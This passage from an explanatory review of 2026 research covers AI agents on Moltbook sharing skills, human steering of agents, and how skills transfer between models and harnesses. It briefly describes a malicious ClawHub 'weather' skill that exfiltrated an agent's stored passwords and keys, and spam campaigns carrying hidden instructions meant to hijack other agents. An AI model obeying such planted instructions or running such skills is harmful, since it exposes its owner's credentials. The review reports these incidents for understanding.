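For *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, a study of peer learning, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected 68,228 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. They removed cryptocurrency spam, which made up 58% of the total, and analysed the remaining 28,683 posts by 4,217 agents. They used keywords in the post titles to separate procedural posts ("skill", "tutorial", "setup") from conceptual ones ("theory", "consciousness").

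Procedural posts averaged 181 comments, compared with 44 for conceptual posts and 51 for all others. One agent's post about a skill that turns an emailed newsletter into a podcast had about 74,000 comments, nearly a quarter of all those on procedural posts. Without that post, the procedural average would still be about 139. The paper's statistical test also compares ranks instead of averages, so a few huge threads could not have produced the result.

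The lead is much smaller in a larger sample. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) analysed 231,080 posts in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, using a different set of keywords. In the first 11 days, procedural posts averaged 47.5 comments, compared with 40.8 for posts about identity and consciousness. By the week of 10 February, procedural posts averaged 2.2 comments and identity and consciousness posts 2.4. Agents did discuss practical skills a lot, but these posts were only modestly more popular, and only at first.

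The peer-learning study also found 11.4 statements for every question. In the human learning communities that Chen and colleagues use as a benchmark, questions outnumber statements by between two and five to one. Their method counts a post as a question only if a question mark appears in the title or the first sentence, so it misses some questions, but hardly enough to explain a gap that size. With so few questions, the forum is a poor match for peer learning as teachers understand it. Chen and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for sounding informative.

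Comments were distributed very unevenly across posts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every post gets the same number of comments and close to 1 when one post gets nearly all of them, was 0.91. Online course forums typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues call the unevenness participation inequality and attribute it partly to a small set of very active agents, but the coefficient measures how comments were spread across posts, not across the agents who wrote them. Moltbook's "hot page", which promotes already popular posts, could explain much of the unevenness.

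Two authors independently sorted 138 of the comments, taken from the start of five threads, and agreed fairly well. They classed 22% as approval, 18% as extending the original idea and 19% as spam. Another 12%, or about 17 comments, mentioned applying the advice, as in "Saving this to my local learnings". These comments are the closest the study comes to evidence of adoption, but nobody checked whether the agents saved anything.

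Chen and colleagues distinguish talk that resembles learning, changes in what an agent does (such as saving advice to its memory files), and learning that involves real understanding. They claim to have measured the talk and make no claim about understanding. They also report some signs of changed behaviour, citing agents that referred back to earlier posts.

Much of the talk was also one-sided. In the larger sample, 93% of 1.55 million comments answered the original post rather than another comment, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "parallel monologue". Moltbook supplied only the first 100 comments on each post, which may exaggerate the pattern in busy threads, but the pattern also appears in the later, quieter weeks, when most threads were short enough to collect in full. Average comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 in the week of 10 February, when more than half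 of posts got none. To improve a skill, its author needs someone to report that, for example, step 3 fails, and then to try the repaired version. Exchanges like that were rare from the start. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers a snapshot taken about five days after the launch. Building tools was already one of the six main themes, but few agents replied to those that had replied to them.

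### A month on several platforms

In *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, the same group (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) read posts every day for a month on a wider set of sites, including Moltbook, The Colony (a site for longer reflective writing) and 4claw (an anonymous discussion board). They describe agents sharing whole procedures as well as opinions. One agent posted a workflow for test-driven development (writing the tests before the code), adapted to AI systems that don't give the same output every time. Another published the full email-to-podcast procedure and got suggestions about how to divide up the text and personalise the result.

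In the best-known episode, an agent checked all 286 skills then on ClawHub against YARA rules, text patterns that security researchers use to recognise malicious software. One skill, which claimed to report the weather, read the file where the agent kept its passwords and keys and sent the contents to an outside website. A second agent publicised the discovery in a post arguing that a `SKILL.md` is like an unsigned program. The post eventually had 112,796 comments, according to the larger Moltbook study by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report in the month-long observation that agents built tools for verifying skills within 24 hours.

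This is good evidence that a warning can spread quickly among agents and that some will produce something useful in response. It is weaker evidence that agents protected themselves. The paper doesn't identify the tools or report how many agents ran them, and it doesn't establish whether the agents started the work themselves or their owners, who had every reason to be alarmed, told them to do it. Nor is there a count of agents that removed the weather skill after reading the post. (The wider record of malicious skills is much longer than this one case.)

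Most of the new sites did not do well. Members of these communities listed more than 130 platforms for agents, and at least 40% soon stopped working, leaving empty pages or domain names for sale. According to ColonistOne, an account that had registered on more than 130 sites, the survivors were those where participants answered each other and sometimes changed their minds.

Agents barely traded with one another. Several platforms let agents sell skills or do freelance work for each other, but Chen and colleagues put the total value of transactions at effectively zero. This figure is rough because they don't explain how they measured it, and early because the observation ended in February. Demand was plausibly low because agents work on jobs that people give them. An agent has little to buy unless its owner needs something, and an owner who needs a skill can usually download one for free.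 Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that all the real value came from demand that people initiated.

This study's design is weak for anything beyond noticing interesting cases. One person did the coding, so no second reader could catch doubtful interpretations. The authors also ran their own agents and took part in the communities they described. They compared several platforms to reduce the risk of bias, and they say the paper is meant to suggest research questions rather than present empirical findings. The three papers by this group are not three independent confirmations, because they share most of their authors and draw on Moltbook data from overlapping weeks.

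### How much of it the agents do themselves

Human steering is the most serious complication. In the peer-learning study, Chen and colleagues estimate from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people guided 15–20% of the active posters to some degree. Li's estimate, based on timing, is much higher. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas people send instructions at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals between posts by their average, then classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

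A security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours allowed a partial check of whether irregular timing indicates human involvement, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, which is consistent with their owners paying close attention. The 54.8% figure is still uncertain, because an unreliable computer can also make an agent post irregularly, and Li found no link between timing and two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's social media account. The 15–20% estimate is probably too low, though, since it relies partly on owners disclosing that they steer their agents.

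The podcast skill, the most discussed in the peer-learning study, began with a person's request. The agent explained in a post, which Chen and colleagues reproduce in part, that its owner, a family doctor, received a medical newsletter every day and asked for an audio version to play on the way to work. The agent may well have decided by itself to post about the skill, but the post alone doesn't show that.

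Spam distorts the comment counts as well. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments over the first two weeks, often less than a second apart, until Moltbook intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. The peer-learning study covers most of the same period and filtered out spam posts but not spam comments, so its huge comment totals are a poor measure of interest. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around the site's checks on who was posting and ran large spam campaigns, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack other agents.

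Shared defaults can also look like shared learning. In the month-long observation, Chen and colleagues noticed that many agents organised their memories in the same way, with a file of long-term lessons, a daily log, notes on tools and a folder of skills. OpenClaw comes with nearly that arrangement already installed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the agents started with a common layout instead of converging on one. They still see some real adaptation, because agents debated alternatives and one announced a search-based memory that it said cut token use by 95%. Some agents may have adapted, but the debate shows only that they can discuss other designs. An agent that replaced its default memory after reading such a post would be better evidence.

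### Whether agents influence one another

Several later studies tested for influence more directly, by checking whether an agent's writing changes after it meets other agents' posts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a model to convert each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an agent commented on another agent's post, they compared that post with the 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards:

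`influence = average similarity after − average similarity before`

A positive result would mean that the agent had moved towards what it had read. The results were centred on zero and were similar to those for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The team also found that agents did not move towards their own most upvoted posts or away from their least popular ones, and randomly shuffling the votes gave almost the same results.

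*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, seems to contradict this. It found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the customs of particular communities, and became more hostile in threads that began with hostile posts. The first and third findings can be reconciled with the earlier evidence, because an agent can post more often after receiving upvotes without writing more of the same thing, and a hostile thread can affect an agent's next reply without affecting its later posts. The finding about community customs is harder to reconcile, but it could have an explanation other than influence. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) describes a study by Li and others in which some Moltbook communities became more alike internally, which the researchers linked to which agents joined and which stayed.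 A community can become more uniform because dissimilar agents leave, even if the remaining agents don't change.

The longest of these studies, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), tracked 30,076 regularly active agents between late January and mid-June. Each agent's output tended to become gradually less varied and slightly more like that of others. Li and colleagues had found no such trend, but their data ended in February. Growing similarity doesn't prove that agents copy each other, since language models tend to write alike anyway. Interviews with 11 owners, followed by a survey of 53, suggested that the agents that stayed original had owners who supplied unusual material and revised it when the output became repetitive. In communities with more of these original agents, everyone else's posts were also more varied. The original agents may have influenced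 the others, or such communities may attract more varied members.

These tests make broad mutual influence on Moltbook look unlikely, at least in the early weeks. But they all measure text, so they would not detect an agent that installed another agent's backup skill and used it every night without changing what it posted.

### Talking about a skill and adopting it

None of the Moltbook studies described here tracks whether agents install the skills recommended to them. An agent has adopted a skill only if it installs the skill and loads it when a suitable task comes up, and a comment promising to try the skill isn't evidence of either.

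Download figures, like the install counts on skills.sh, don't show whether a skill was used. Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether an agent or a person chose the skill, or whether another agent's post influenced the choice.

Agents can install skills without a person picking each one. *SkillNet* (2026) describes a system that pools skills from many sources and lets an OpenClaw agent search the shared collection before an unfamiliar task, then download and follow any that match. A person has to install SkillNet first, and the agent then acts on search results rather than another agent's advice. The same agent could also download and follow a skill after reading a forum post, but evidence of how often this happens is missing.

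A fairly simple experiment could supply that evidence. Researchers could recruit owners, write several harmless and useful skills, and have one agent recommend each skill to a random half of the owners' agents. With the owners' permission, they could then read the logs and compare how many agents in each half installed the skill and how many later used it in their work. If they also recorded each agent's model, they could test whether recommendations pass as easily between agents on different models as between agents on the same one.

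## Whether a skill works on a different model

An agent that finds a skill in a registry or on a forum often runs a different model from the one the skill was made with. The agent's model may misread a step, lose its place in a long procedure, or already have a better way of doing the job. *Transfer* is the use of a skill by a model, harness or role other than the one it was made with. The transfer is *negative* if the agent does worse with the skill than without it.

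Seven papers from 2026 tested skills on models that had not created them. The skills helped more often than not, sometimes by a large amount, but in the paper that tested the most model pairs, they made performance worse in three cases out of ten. All the models tested are older than today's best ones.

### Measuring transfer

Let `s(i,j)` be the score of model j with a skill made by model i, and `b(j)` the score of model j with no skill. Three measures follow:

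```
gain                = s(i,j) − b(j)
retention ratio     = s(i,j) / s(i,i)
own-skill advantage = s(j,j) − s(i,j)
```

Transfer is negative when the gain is below zero. The retention ratio compares the borrower's score with the score of the model that made the skill. The own-skill advantage is how much better the borrower does with a skill of its own than with the borrowed one, so it is below zero when the borrowed skill is better.

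*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 29.6% with no skills, 65.0% with skills made by Claude Opus 4.6, and 69.8% with skills it had made itself. Opus scored 71.1% with its own skills.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| - | - | - |
| Gain | 65.0 − 29.6 | 35.4 points |
| Retention ratio | 65.0 / 71.1 | 91.4% |
| Own-skill advantage | 69.8 − 65.0 | 4.8 points |

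The retention ratio is the least useful of the three because it depends on both the quality of the skill and the ability of the model using it. If Opus had passed on an empty file, both models would have scored their no-skill baselines, 30.6% for Opus and 29.6% for GPT-5.2, and retention would have been 96.7%, higher than for the real skill. Retention can also understate how much a skill helps a weak model. Mistral Large 3 went from 4.9% to 43.1% with Opus's skills, a bigger gain than GPT-5.2's, but its retention was only 60.6%.

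*SKILLADAM* (2026) contains an even clearer example. It moved skills from GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, including some made with a rival method called SkillOpt. The SkillOpt skills had the same retention, 76.1%, on a spreadsheet benchmark and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With these skills, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 36.1% to 61.4% on the spreadsheets, but its ALFWorld score fell from 73.1% to 66.4%, which is negative transfer. The exact size of that fall is uncertain because the no-skill score comes from the SkillOpt paper, not from a new run in the same set-up.

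Comparing gains between models also takes some care, because a model that already does well has less room to improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 44.1 points from Opus's skills, and GPT-5.2 gained 35.4. But without the skills, Haiku failed 89.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 failed 70.4%, so each model closed about half of the gap to a perfect score.

A skill can also cause many new failures while barely changing the overall score. *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran each task with and without the skill, then counted *repairs*, failures the skill turned into successes, and *regressions*, successes it turned into failures. On 255 ALFWorld tasks, a skill based on Llama 3.1 8B's own runs produced 51 repairs and 57 regressions for that model. The result changed on 108 tasks, but the score fell by only 2.4 points.

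### Skills tested on the tasks they came from

Zhang and colleagues used 85 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for testing skills, and had the model develop skills for each task separately. The model writes a skill and tries it. A second session of the same model, which can't see the skill, writes tests for the output and explains any failures. Once the output passes those tests, the benchmark's real test runs and returns only "pass" or "fail". The real test can run up to five times, and the system keeps the best version of the skill.

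Six other models then used Opus's skills on the same 85 tasks, and all of them improved, by between 35.4 and 44.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the skills capture the structure of the task rather than the peculiarities of one model. Another possible explanation is that a skill revised until it passes one particular task contains most of the solution to that task, including working scripts that any reasonably capable model can run. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because none of the models used the skills on a new task.

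*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) removed the pass-or-fail signal. (It shares two authors with *CoEvoSkills*, so the papers aren't fully independent.) Its system researches the task on the web, writes a skill, and checks it with tests based on facts it found, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. Opus 4.6 gained 18.1 points on SkillsBench this way, less than half the 40.5 points it gained in the earlier paper. The two methods differ in other ways, but feedback from the real test probably explains part of the difference.

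Yan and colleagues next gave skills made with Opus to four weaker models. Skills from their own method helped, and those from a rival method, Memento, worked reasonably well. With skills from another rival, AutoSkill, the models scored lower than they did with no skills. They suggest that AutoSkill's skills are too closely tied to the model that made them. But in their main results, the skills didn't help Opus 4.6 either, which scored 24.7% with them and 25.5% with none. A simpler explanation is that the skills were unhelpful to begin with, so their failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer.

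The two papers also disagree about the baselines. Both report no-skill scores for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2 in Codex on nearly the same set of tasks. One reports 30.6% and 29.6%, the other 25.5% and 25.0%. Those differences are about as large as GPT-5.2's own-skill advantage of 4.8 points, or roughly four tasks out of 85, so that advantage is too small to conclude that models do better with their own skills. Zhang and colleagues also did not give the six borrowing models the benchmark's human-written skills, with which Opus scored 53.5%. The borrowed skills clearly beat having no skill, but nobody knows whether they would beat an expert's.

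*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on eight hard tasks, using their own skills and each other's. Each skill is a short program that chains several tool calls together and that an agent can run with a single command. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 each made a set of skills while solving the tasks. All four models then solved the tasks again with each set, without being able to write new skills.

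With Claude's skills, every model completed every task and used 54–81% fewer tokens than without skills. MiniMax's skills were much worse, and their effect on token use ranged from an 18% saving to a 48% increase. A perfect score on eight tasks is limited evidence, since a model that normally succeeds 70% of the time would complete all eight about once in 17 attempts. The token savings are more informative, but they depend on how many tokens the model wasted without skills. Chen and colleagues point out that Claude saved 69.2% with Gemini's skills, while Gemini saved only 14.8% with the same ones. On the full benchmark, though, Claude used about twice as many tokens as Gemini without skills, so it had more to save.

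*WORK2SKILL* (2026), the fourth paper to reuse its tasks, has a model write a skill from a screen recording of someone doing an office or everyday job on a computer. GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills from the same recordings, and both models then attempted 64 tasks with each set. All four combinations scored above the no-skill baseline, one of them by only about a point.

### Skills tested on new tasks

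The other three papers tested skills on tasks that weren't used to make them. This is closer to how people use a public skill, since someone who downloads a spreadsheet skill has different spreadsheets from its author.

*SKILLADAM* has the narrowest design, with one maker, one borrower and six benchmarks. Its skills raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 48.9% to 67.8% and improved its score on every benchmark. SkillOpt's skills raised the average to 63.1%, despite the loss on ALFWorld. *SKILLADAM* records known problems and attempted fixes while it revises a skill. The researchers suggest that this record steers the skill towards the task and away from wording that suits one model, but they did not test the record's effect on transfer separately.

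Ma and colleagues tested six models with skills from their own and each other's runs on four benchmarks, which covered household chores, science experiments, web navigation and social reasoning. Each benchmark had 100 new tasks. Excluding the cases where a model used a skill from its own runs, there are 30 pairs per benchmark and 120 in total. In 70% of these pairs, the model using the other's skill did at least as well as its baseline, and in 42% it gained more than 5 points. It did worse in the other 36 pairs (30%). Some of those losses are probably noise, since a single task changes the score by a full point.

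The 70% figure is generous because it includes skills that the system rejected. The system tests each skill on practice tasks before release and rejects it unless repairs outnumber regressions by at least two, or by 5% of the practice tasks if that is more. Ma and colleagues kept each rejected skill in the comparison as an empty one, which can't change a score, so each rejection adds five pairs to the unharmed group. Empty skills don't inflate the 42%, because they can't produce a gain.

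*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results. In its system, a model attempts practice tasks and keeps a wiki of what went wrong and what worked. The model then proposes one change to its skills at a time, and the system keeps the change only if the score on a separate set of tasks improves. The researchers tested skills from Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemini-3.5-Flash with five models on five benchmarks. To reduce the effect of luck, they repeated the whole skill-development process three times and averaged the scores.

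Of the 56 scores for borrowed skills, 49 are above the no-skill baseline. All seven losses are on two benchmarks, one about spreadsheets and one about finding answers in long documents. Four are 1.2 points or less, but the largest is 32.4 points.

| Paper | Skills from → used by | Test tasks | Result for borrowed skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| Zhang and colleagues | Opus 4.6 → six models | 85, reused | All six models gained 35–44 points |
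| Yan and colleagues | Opus 4.6 → four weaker models | SkillsBench, reused | Two methods' skills helped; a third's did harm |
| Chen and colleagues | Four models, crossed | 8, reused | Claude's skills always succeeded; MiniMax's often wasted tokens |
| *WORK2SKILL* | Two models, crossed | 64, reused | Both borrowers gained, by 1.1 and 12.4 points |
| *SKILLADAM* | GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.4-mini | Six benchmarks, new | Its own skills always helped; SkillOpt's did harm on one benchmark |
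| Ma and colleagues | Six models, crossed | 400, new | 70% of 120 pairs unharmed |
| Tang and colleagues | Three models → five models | Five benchmarks, new | 49 of 56 scores above baseline |

All three experiments with new tasks found some negative transfer. Zhang and colleagues and *WORK2SKILL* found the least, but both tested skills on the same tasks the skills came from. A skill's results on those tasks therefore poorly predict how well it will work for someone else.

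The direction of transfer also matters. Zhang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and *SKILLADAM* moved skills only from a strong model to models about equally strong or weaker. The largest loss in any of the seven papers came from moving a skill from a weaker model to a stronger one.

### Whether stronger models make better skills

Chen and colleagues argue that the quality of the model that makes a skill matters more than the ability of the model that uses it, and they recommend stocking shared libraries with skills from highly capable models. *WORK2SKILL* seems to support them. GPT-5.5 scored 9.5 points higher with its own skills than with Qwen's, and Qwen scored 2.6 points higher with GPT-5.5's skills than with its own. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that the most useful skills in their household-chores tests came, on average, from the runs of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small, old model, and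 that in their science tests they came from GPT-5.4-Nano.

The experiments varied different things, which explains most of this disagreement. *WORK2SKILL* used the same recordings throughout and changed the writer. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini write every skill and changed only the model whose runs it studied. Their result means that a weak model's experience can be valuable, but it isn't evidence about whether a weak model writes skills well.

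Weak models may even provide better material for this method, which learns by comparing a failed run with a similar successful one. In the paper's main test, GPT-5.4-Mini solved 93% of the household tasks without any skill, which left few failures to study. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 69%, which left plenty of failures and successes to compare.

Tang and colleagues had each model write skills from experience it had gathered itself. Three of their models used skills from each of two Qwen models, one with 4 billion parameters (the numbers in the network, a rough measure of a model's size) and one with 27 billion. On spreadsheets, the three scored 25 to 45 points higher with the larger Qwen's skills than with the smaller one's. On the other four benchmarks, the difference ranged from 1.9 points in favour of the smaller Qwen's skills to 6.4 points in favour of the larger one's.

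A model that is good at the tasks does not necessarily make good skills. Without skills, MiniMax solved 18 of SkillCraft's 21 hard tasks and Gemini solved 16, yet MiniMax made the worst skills of the four models. A model can also write instructions it cannot follow itself. In the long-document tests, the small Qwen's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised the larger Qwen's from 42.1% to 52.9%. Tang and colleagues looked at the runs and found that smaller models got distracted by the long documents and went back to their usual way of reading, while stronger ones followed the search procedure.

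In that paper, models often did better with a borrowed skill than with one of their own. This happened in 23 of the 54 cases where a model had both, and three more were ties. Qwen-3.5-9B, for example, scored 33.6% on spreadsheets with its own skills and 50.5% with those of the larger Qwen.

The choice of score can change the answer too. In *WORK2SKILL*, Qwen's skills raised GPT-5.5's average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, by only 1.1 points. But the number of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed in full rose from 15 to 25 out of 64. With GPT-5.5's own skills, it rose to 31. When Qwen did the work, changing which model wrote the skills only changed the number of completed tasks from eight to nine.

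A strong model is still a sensible default for writing skills, particularly from difficult raw material such as screen recordings. But testing skills on the models that will use them is a better way to choose skills for a shared library than checking whether a strong model made them. Admitting only skills made by strong models would have let in SkillOpt's ALFWorld skill, which came from GPT-5.5, and kept out the small Qwen's mathematics skills, which more than doubled the scores of Gemma-4-31B and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

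### General procedures and workarounds

The spreadsheet results of Tang and colleagues are the best evidence on why a skill fails to transfer. Scores are percentages.

| Model using the skill | No skill | Small Qwen's skills | Large Qwen's skills | Gemini's skills |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 (own) | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 (own) | 76.0 |
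| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 (own) |

The better a model did without help, the less it gained from the small Qwen's skills. The small Qwen itself gained 6.5 points, the two larger Qwens gained almost nothing, Gemma lost 11.2 points, and Gemini lost 32.4.

Those skills contained *workarounds*, instructions that make up for one model's weaknesses, such as writing Python in single-line commands and following rules for converting text strings. These prevented errors that the small Qwen often made. But they kept Gemini from writing one script for the whole job, which it was able to do. The skills also split the checking into many small steps, and Gemini sometimes reached its action limit before finishing. A higher limit might have reduced the damage, so the test set-up was partly responsible.

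The mathematics skills transferred well in every direction. The small Qwen's skills raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%, and the large Qwen's raised it to 73.9%, slightly more than the 72.6% Gemini reached with its own. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the skills contain general procedures. The type of task may be part of the reason, because advice about reasoning lets a capable model work in its own way, while advice about exact commands replaces what the model would have done.

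The line between the two kinds of advice is not always clear. On ALFWorld, the large Qwen kept picking up an object, examining it and putting it back. Its skill gained the rule "Never Return an Item to Its Origin Location", which is clearly a workaround for that habit. Yet the large Qwen's ALFWorld skills helped all four of the other models, including Gemini, which gained 0.9 points. Other models may have the same habit, and a model without it loses little by following the rule. Whether a rule was written to correct one model's mistakes matters less than whether it forbids something another model does well.

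This makes old skills a growing risk as models improve, because a skill that helped a weak model work around its limits can hinder a stronger one. Rerunning a few tasks with and without the skill after each upgrade would catch the worst cases. The `incident-report` skill from the first section would probably still work well, since step 2 tells the agent to choose a severity level from a reference file but doesn't specify how. If its author had added "read the log 50 lines at a time" to help a model with a small context window, that instruction would needlessly slow down a later model with a larger one.

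### Changing the harness

Some of these experiments changed the harness along with the model. Zhang and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 in Codex, and the other four models in Terminus-2. GPT-5.2's own skills came from work in Codex and Opus's from work in Claude Code. The own-skill advantage of 4.8 points could be due to the model, the harness, or chance.

A proper test of the harness keeps the model and skill fixed and needs four scores, with and without the skill in each harness:

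```
harness effect = (gain in new harness) − (gain in old harness)
```

Gertler and colleagues found that harness settings alone can change how many tasks a model completes. An agent could therefore do better after a move to a different model even if the skill had become useless, so it is important to measure the no-skill baseline both before and after the move.

*SKILLADAM* avoids the problem by having the model work directly with each benchmark's tools, with no separate harness. SkillOpt's developers also ran tests across harnesses, but *SKILLADAM* compares the two methods only without a harness, so its transfer figures cover only transfer between models.

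Skills made with Memento lowered GPT-5.2's score in Codex from 25.0% to 15.6%, and the harness may be part of the reason. The same method's skills raised Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from 25.5% to 30.1% and worked reasonably well on four weaker models in Terminus-2. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.7 as the model behind Memento in these tests, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was also using skills written by a Claude model. It is odd that much weaker models did better with them. Perhaps GPT-5.2 interprets such skills poorly, or something about them doesn't work in Codex. Running GPT-5.2 in Terminus-2 would help distinguish these explanations.

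Simpler obstacles come up before the model reads anything. The skill format is the same everywhere, but 75 agents between them look for a project's skills in 54 different folders. Installers such as Vercel's exist largely so that users don't have to deal with these differences.

A skill in the right folder can still fail because of what its files contain. Suppose step 1 of `incident-report` gave the script's location as `.claude/skills/incident-report/scripts/timeline.py`. Codex could find the skill in its own folder and the agent could open it, but the command would fail in any project without a `.claude` folder. The original version avoids this by using the short path `scripts/timeline.py`. Header fields that only Claude Code supports cause similar problems.

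### Installed, triggered and useful

A skill is *installed* on an agent if the harness can find it, *triggered* if the agent loads it for a suitable task, and *useful* if the agent then does better than it would have without the skill. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next. People often say that a skill "works" on another agent when they mean only that it is installed.

Most of the experiments above tested only usefulness. Tang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, *SKILLADAM* and *WORK2SKILL* all put the text of the skill straight into the model's prompt, so the model could not overlook it. Tang and colleagues did this to measure the quality of the skills separately from triggering failures. Zhang and colleagues installed the skills as folders but told the agent in the task instructions that skills were available, which ordinary users rarely do.

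The gains in these papers are therefore probably higher than those in everyday use. If a skill adds 20 points whenever an agent loads it, installs correctly on 90% of machines, and triggers on 60% of the tasks it suits, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.6 × 20, or about 11 points. These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary with the model and harness. A skill could seem to transfer badly between two models when one of them never opens it.

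A skill that runs without errors isn't necessarily useful. Chen and colleagues let skills call other skills, several layers deep. Depending on the model, 95–99% of the calls ran successfully, but GPT-5.2 completed only 79% of the tasks, down from 90% with simple skills. One cause was missing data. For example, a skill that looked up dog breeds returned blank fields for rare ones, and a skill that relied on it crashed.

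The three questions need different evidence. For Agent C, the OpenAI model in Codex, the company could check the list of skills at the start of a session to see whether `incident-report` was installed, and the log to see whether C opened it after an outage. To find out whether the skill helped, the company would have to give C the same past outages with and without it, and have someone grade the reports without knowing which ones were written with the skill.

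## Building one library from many agents' experience

When an agent solves a problem with a step of the `incident-report` skill, the solution usually stays in that agent's session, so another agent with the same skill may have to solve the problem again. Several systems from 2026 try to prevent this by gathering what many agents have learned and using it to revise the skills they share.

Pooling should also make the revisions better, because different users run the same skill on different tasks and machines. Suppose `timeline.py` puts events in the wrong order when a log mixes time zones. Most agents would never see such a log, and the first one that did might blame the log. If several agents reported the same failure on logs that mixed time zones, it would be clear that the script was probably at fault. Successful runs also help, because they show which parts of the skill don't need to change.

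Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, write the update as:

```
S' = Φ(S, T)
```

Here `S` is the current set of skills, `T` is a collection of *trajectories* (full records of agents' runs), `S'` is the revised set of skills, and `Φ` is whatever procedure produces the revision. Systems differ in who can see `T`, who approves the changes, and whether everyone receives the same `S'`.

### SkillClaw's daily cycle

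SkillClaw, which a team at Alibaba built for OpenClaw and similar harnesses, repeats the same cycle every day:

1. It collects sessions from all users. Each record includes the request, every action, every tool result or error, and the final answer. The steps in between matter because a badly formatted command or a skipped check may not show in the answer.
2. It groups the sessions by the skills they used and puts those that used no skill in a separate group.
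3. A model acting as editor, the *evolver*, reads each group and then revises the skill, creates a new one, or changes nothing. In the no-skill group, it looks for procedures that recur often enough to deserve a skill.
4. At night, idle users' machines run the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day. A model compares the results, and the new version enters the library only if it did better.
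5. All users get the updated library the next day.

In one case, a user asked an agent to go through recent Slack messages and list everything that needed action. The agent fetched every message in full and found the message service's port by trial and error. The revised skill gave the correct port and had the agent skim previews before opening the relevant messages.

The evolver is instructed not to attribute every failure to the skill. If a skill already gives the right address for a service and the agent ignored it, the evolver should leave the skill unchanged. Whether the skill is at fault is hard to judge from the records. Ma, Yang and colleagues call the comparison within each group a "natural ablation", but an ablation experiment removes one component to measure its effect. Here the skill stays the same while the users and tasks change, so the comparison can show where a skill fails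 without establishing that the skill caused the failure.

SkillClaw's test ran for six days with eight simulated users. The tasks came from four of the six categories in WildClawBench, a benchmark of 60 long tasks. Qwen3-Max, now an older model, ran the agents, wrote the revisions and judged them.

| Category | Day 1 (%) | Day 6 (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on days with no new skill text |
| - | - | - | - | - |
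| Social interaction | 54.01 | 60.34 | 6.33 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73 | 34.55 | 11.82 | 4.55 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57 | 21.80 | 10.23 | 0 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00 | 32.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The last column comes from comparing the daily scores with the log of nightly decisions. On two nights, the log records only a retest of an unchanged library, yet the category's score rose the next day. The system accepted a retest only if it beat the best score so far, so chance could raise the reported scores but not lower them. Safety skills had changed on three earlier nights, but the score didn't move until the retest. Without the two retest increases, the average gain falls from 9.1 points to 6.0, and all of the remaining gain comes from revisions made on the first night.

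Validation was at least selective. The evolver proposed new text on 19 nights, counting each category separately, and validation accepted it on six. Ma, Yang and colleagues argue that the library cannot get worse because only improvements get in. That would be true if chance did not affect the test and the next day's tasks resembled the last day's. An eight-point swing with the same skills suggests that chance plays a large part.

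The experiment also doesn't test whether pooling sessions from many users helps, since it has no comparison with a library built from one user's sessions. Every agent ran Qwen3-Max, so the results provide no evidence about groups of agents running different models.

In a smaller test with three custom tasks, one round of such revisions raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as where to save the file and in what format. The score for interpreting deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose from 41.1% to 48.0%.

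### Sharing edits instead of trajectories

SkillClaw requires users to send complete session records to a central server. For an outage report, these could include customers' names from the log and the results of database queries. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps these records on the user's machine and sends only proposed edits. The idea comes from federated learning, in which many devices help train one model without handing over their data.

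Each participating agent, or *client*, has its own library. For client `i`, one round looks like this:

```
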